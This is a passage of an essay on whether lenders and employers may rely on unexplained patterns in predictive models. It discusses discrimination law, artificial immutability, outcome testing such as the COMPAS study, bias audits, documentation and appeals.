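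Wachter finds that such groups rarely meet the usual conditions for protection. The law tends to protect traits that people cannot change or should not have to, that have little to do with merit, that have exposed people to oppression in the past, and that society recognises as an identity. People who apply for loans at night on new phones share no history of oppression and do not know that they form a group. Wachter also thinks the law condemns discrimination because it implies that some groups are worth less than others, and the lender does not look down on these applicants. The EU's Court of Justice has also long resisted adding new protected grounds.

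Wachter would protect these groups anyway, because a rule that people cannot see or predict is as hard to escape as an inborn trait. Applicants cannot adjust their typing to suit a lender if they do not know that it counts, or if the model will treat it differently next month. Wachter calls this artificial immutability and argues that good decision criteria should be stable, transparent, empirically coherent and ethically acceptable.

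This is a strong argument for telling people the rule, but a weaker one for calling the refusal discrimination. If a lender published its phone rule and kept it for five years, applicants could buy a different phone. That would remove most of the artificial immutability, even though the rule would make no more sense than before. A past default is easy to understand but can't be undone, and few people think lenders should ignore it. Wachter's demand for empirical coherence might still exclude the phone rule, but someone would then have to decide how much evidence a lender needs.

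The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary rule is harmful when many employers use it, because it can then shut the same people out of a range of opportunities.

Suppose 1,000 people each apply to ten employers, and every employer arbitrarily rejects a fifth of them, for a total of 2,000 refusals. If each employer uses a different rule and the rejections are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given person is about one in ten million. If all ten use the same rule, they reject the same 200 people, who cannot get a job from any of them.

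One objection is that sensible rules have the same effect. Ten airlines that all require good eyesight will reject the same would-be pilots, and hardly anyone thinks this unfair. So for the rejections to be unfair, the rule must also lack a good reason, and a strange factor that reliably predicts performance is not arbitrary in the way a coin toss is. Creel and Hellman's argument fits best where an employer has chosen one of many equally accurate models for no particular reason. Employers can then solve the problem by using different models, without making more mistakes. But if the strange factor improves predictions, some employers would have to do without it to give some rejected applicants a second chance.

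### Whether machines face a stricter standard than people

An employer might reply that nobody demands this much of a human interviewer. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli classifies systems by how well a trained expert can follow their workings, and puts people in the same class as deep neural networks. When judges and managers give reasons for a decision, they describe what they believed and wanted, not the brain processes that led to it. Zerilli thinks explanations of roughly this form are often enough to assess whether an automated decision is justified, provided they also track how the system behaves.

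*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm is involved. People lie about their reasons, and often they do not know them and make them up afterwards. An investigator can rerun a model with the candidate's sex changed, which is impossible with an interview, and can also see which data the builders used and what outcome they trained it to predict. According to the paper, however, this works only if the law requires organisations to store the model and its training data and make them available. Without such safeguards, it warns, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

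Their argument weakens the part of Grimmelmann and Westreich's rule that exempts employers from the duty to explain if they designed their selection procedure in the traditional way. Grimmelmann and Westreich reason that someone can ask the designers. But the designers may offer a respectable reason that had nothing to do with their choice, or a false belief that they sincerely hold. A court that accepted their story but demanded causal evidence from employers with models would apply a double standard.

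The court could remove the double standard by demanding evidence for both human judgments and unexplained patterns. If managers reject everyone with a gap in their work history, and this excludes more women than men, they should also have to show that such gaps are relevant to the job. Unexplained patterns don't become more acceptable just because human reasons are often poor.

Zerilli's comparison is also better at explaining what a model does than why its pattern holds. Describing the phone model as believing that night-time applicants with new phones are bad risks will correctly predict its refusals. If a loan officer expressed the same belief, we could ask why, and the officer might mention a run of fraud cases at the branch, which someone could check. The model provides only the correlation, so its owner has to look for the reason elsewhere.

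A model can also apply an odd preference to every applicant in the country, while an interviewer's odd preference affects only the people that interviewer meets. Exact records are easy to keep for a model and almost impossible to keep for an interviewer's thoughts. These differences justify stricter record-keeping and testing for models, but they do not justify demanding a causal explanation for a pattern only when software found it.

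### Records of who chose what

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that calling a system inscrutable excuses its owners too easily. Someone decided what the system should predict and judged it good enough to use, and that person can give reasons however complicated the model is. Kroll wants organisations to record who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected and why, and how they know that the system meets its goals. Builders of aircraft and medical devices already write documents meant to convince a sceptical expert that their software works as intended.

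A lender could keep a complete record of this kind without understanding the pattern. It might record that taking phones into account reduced mistakes from 12 to 10 per 100 applicants, that nobody knows why, and that a named manager approved their use anyway. The manager would then have to defend relying on an unexplained pattern, which is a fair demand. Selbst and Barocas also favour such records for patterns that people cannot judge by intuition.

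Builders write the records themselves and may leave out whatever looks bad. Kroll acknowledges that poorly documented systems are "remarkably common", even among those that significantly affect people.

Kroll is stricter about some factors than this approach suggests. A borrower's clothes might predict income and therefore repayment, but Kroll would reject a credit model that used them, because wearing nice clothes does not make anyone creditworthy and a model should resist manipulation. People can easily decide this for clothes because they know roughly why clothes correlate with income, but nobody could decide it with confidence for the residence points.

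### Testing outcomes and outside audit

Outcome tests do not depend on what the builders wrote. Kroll's example is ProPublica's study of COMPAS, a tool for predicting rearrest. Among people who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated Black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. ProPublica could discover this without knowing how COMPAS worked.

Such a result is harder to interpret. Suppose police later arrest 60 per cent of people with high ratings and 20 per cent of people with low ones, so that a rating means the same thing in every group. In one group of 1,000 people, 500 have high ratings. Of the 600 people in that group who are not arrested, 200 had a high rating, or 33 per cent. In a second group of 1,000, only 250 have high ratings, and 100 of the 700 who are not arrested had one, or 14 per cent. Unless the tool also became more accurate, equalising those percentages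 would mean that a rating no longer meant the same thing in both groups. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more, because a test can only measure the disparity.

Testers also need to know which group each person belongs to, and removing protected traits from the data can make a problem harder to fix. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a college that relies on recommendation letters from teachers, some of whom are biased against one racial group. Only a model with access to race could learn that students from that group do better than their letters suggest, and correct for the bias.

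An organisation that tests itself can choose the most flattering measure, so some laws require outside auditors. Since 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring yearly independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audit reports from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their software.

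Even a good audit may change nothing. Kroll warns that a system can remain unaccountable even when all the necessary data are available, if the responsible authorities do not act on them. Courts kept using COMPAS after ProPublica published its findings. An applicant who brought the EEOC a perfect audit showing a large racial gap in an employer's hiring could today expect the agency to close the case unless there was also evidence of intent.

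### Appeals to a person

Audits concern groups, but an appeal can help one applicant, though only if the reviewer is able and willing to change the result. Kroll notes that people tend to believe answers from a machine, so a reviewer who sees the score first may just confirm it.

Unexplained patterns also make exceptions hard to judge on appeal. Doctors who knew why the asthma patients survived pneumonia could tell when to ignore the pattern. A loan officer who does not know why phones predict repayment cannot tell which applicants are exceptions. If the officer waives the phone factor for anyone who complains, the lender loses whatever the factor added, but if the officer never waives it, appealing is pointless.

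The officer does better by putting the score aside and judging other evidence, such as bank statements or a letter from an employer. The lender can then track how many people approved on appeal repay their loans. If they default no more often than other borrowers, the appeals are correcting mistakes, and the appeal files may show what the model was missing.

### Refusing to use a prediction

Some predictions may be unfit for use even with good records and a right of appeal. Kroll calls it malpractice to build a system by applying machine learning to data without considering what the results should capture, or to build one that cannot reproduce its results when it should. An institution can give up such predictions, as the Houston school district did in its settlement with the teachers, although nobody had shown that the teachers' scores were wrong.

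The case for refusing to use an unexplained pattern is strongest when a mistake would do serious harm and nobody can find out whether one has occurred. A lender can see whether the people it approved repaid, and can test its model by approving a few people the model would reject. An employer that never hires the people its model rejects gets no such evidence about them. If nobody can explain the pattern either, rejected applicants have to trust a decision that the employer cannot check.

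Refusing to use a pattern that nobody can explain can also do harm. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research on pretrial detention in New York, which found that better predictions would in principle have let judges jail 42 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic defendants would have gained most, because they made up nine of every ten people in jail. A city that refused the algorithm because nobody could explain its patterns would still rely on judges' hunches, which nobody can fully explain either, and would keep many of these defendants in jail.

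Anyone who gives up a model therefore needs another way to decide. The fictional police department had a good alternative, since its old process hired herbivores in proportion to their applications. A lender whose managers once turned away bartenders and barbers would first have to check whether its present loan officers do better than the phone-based model.
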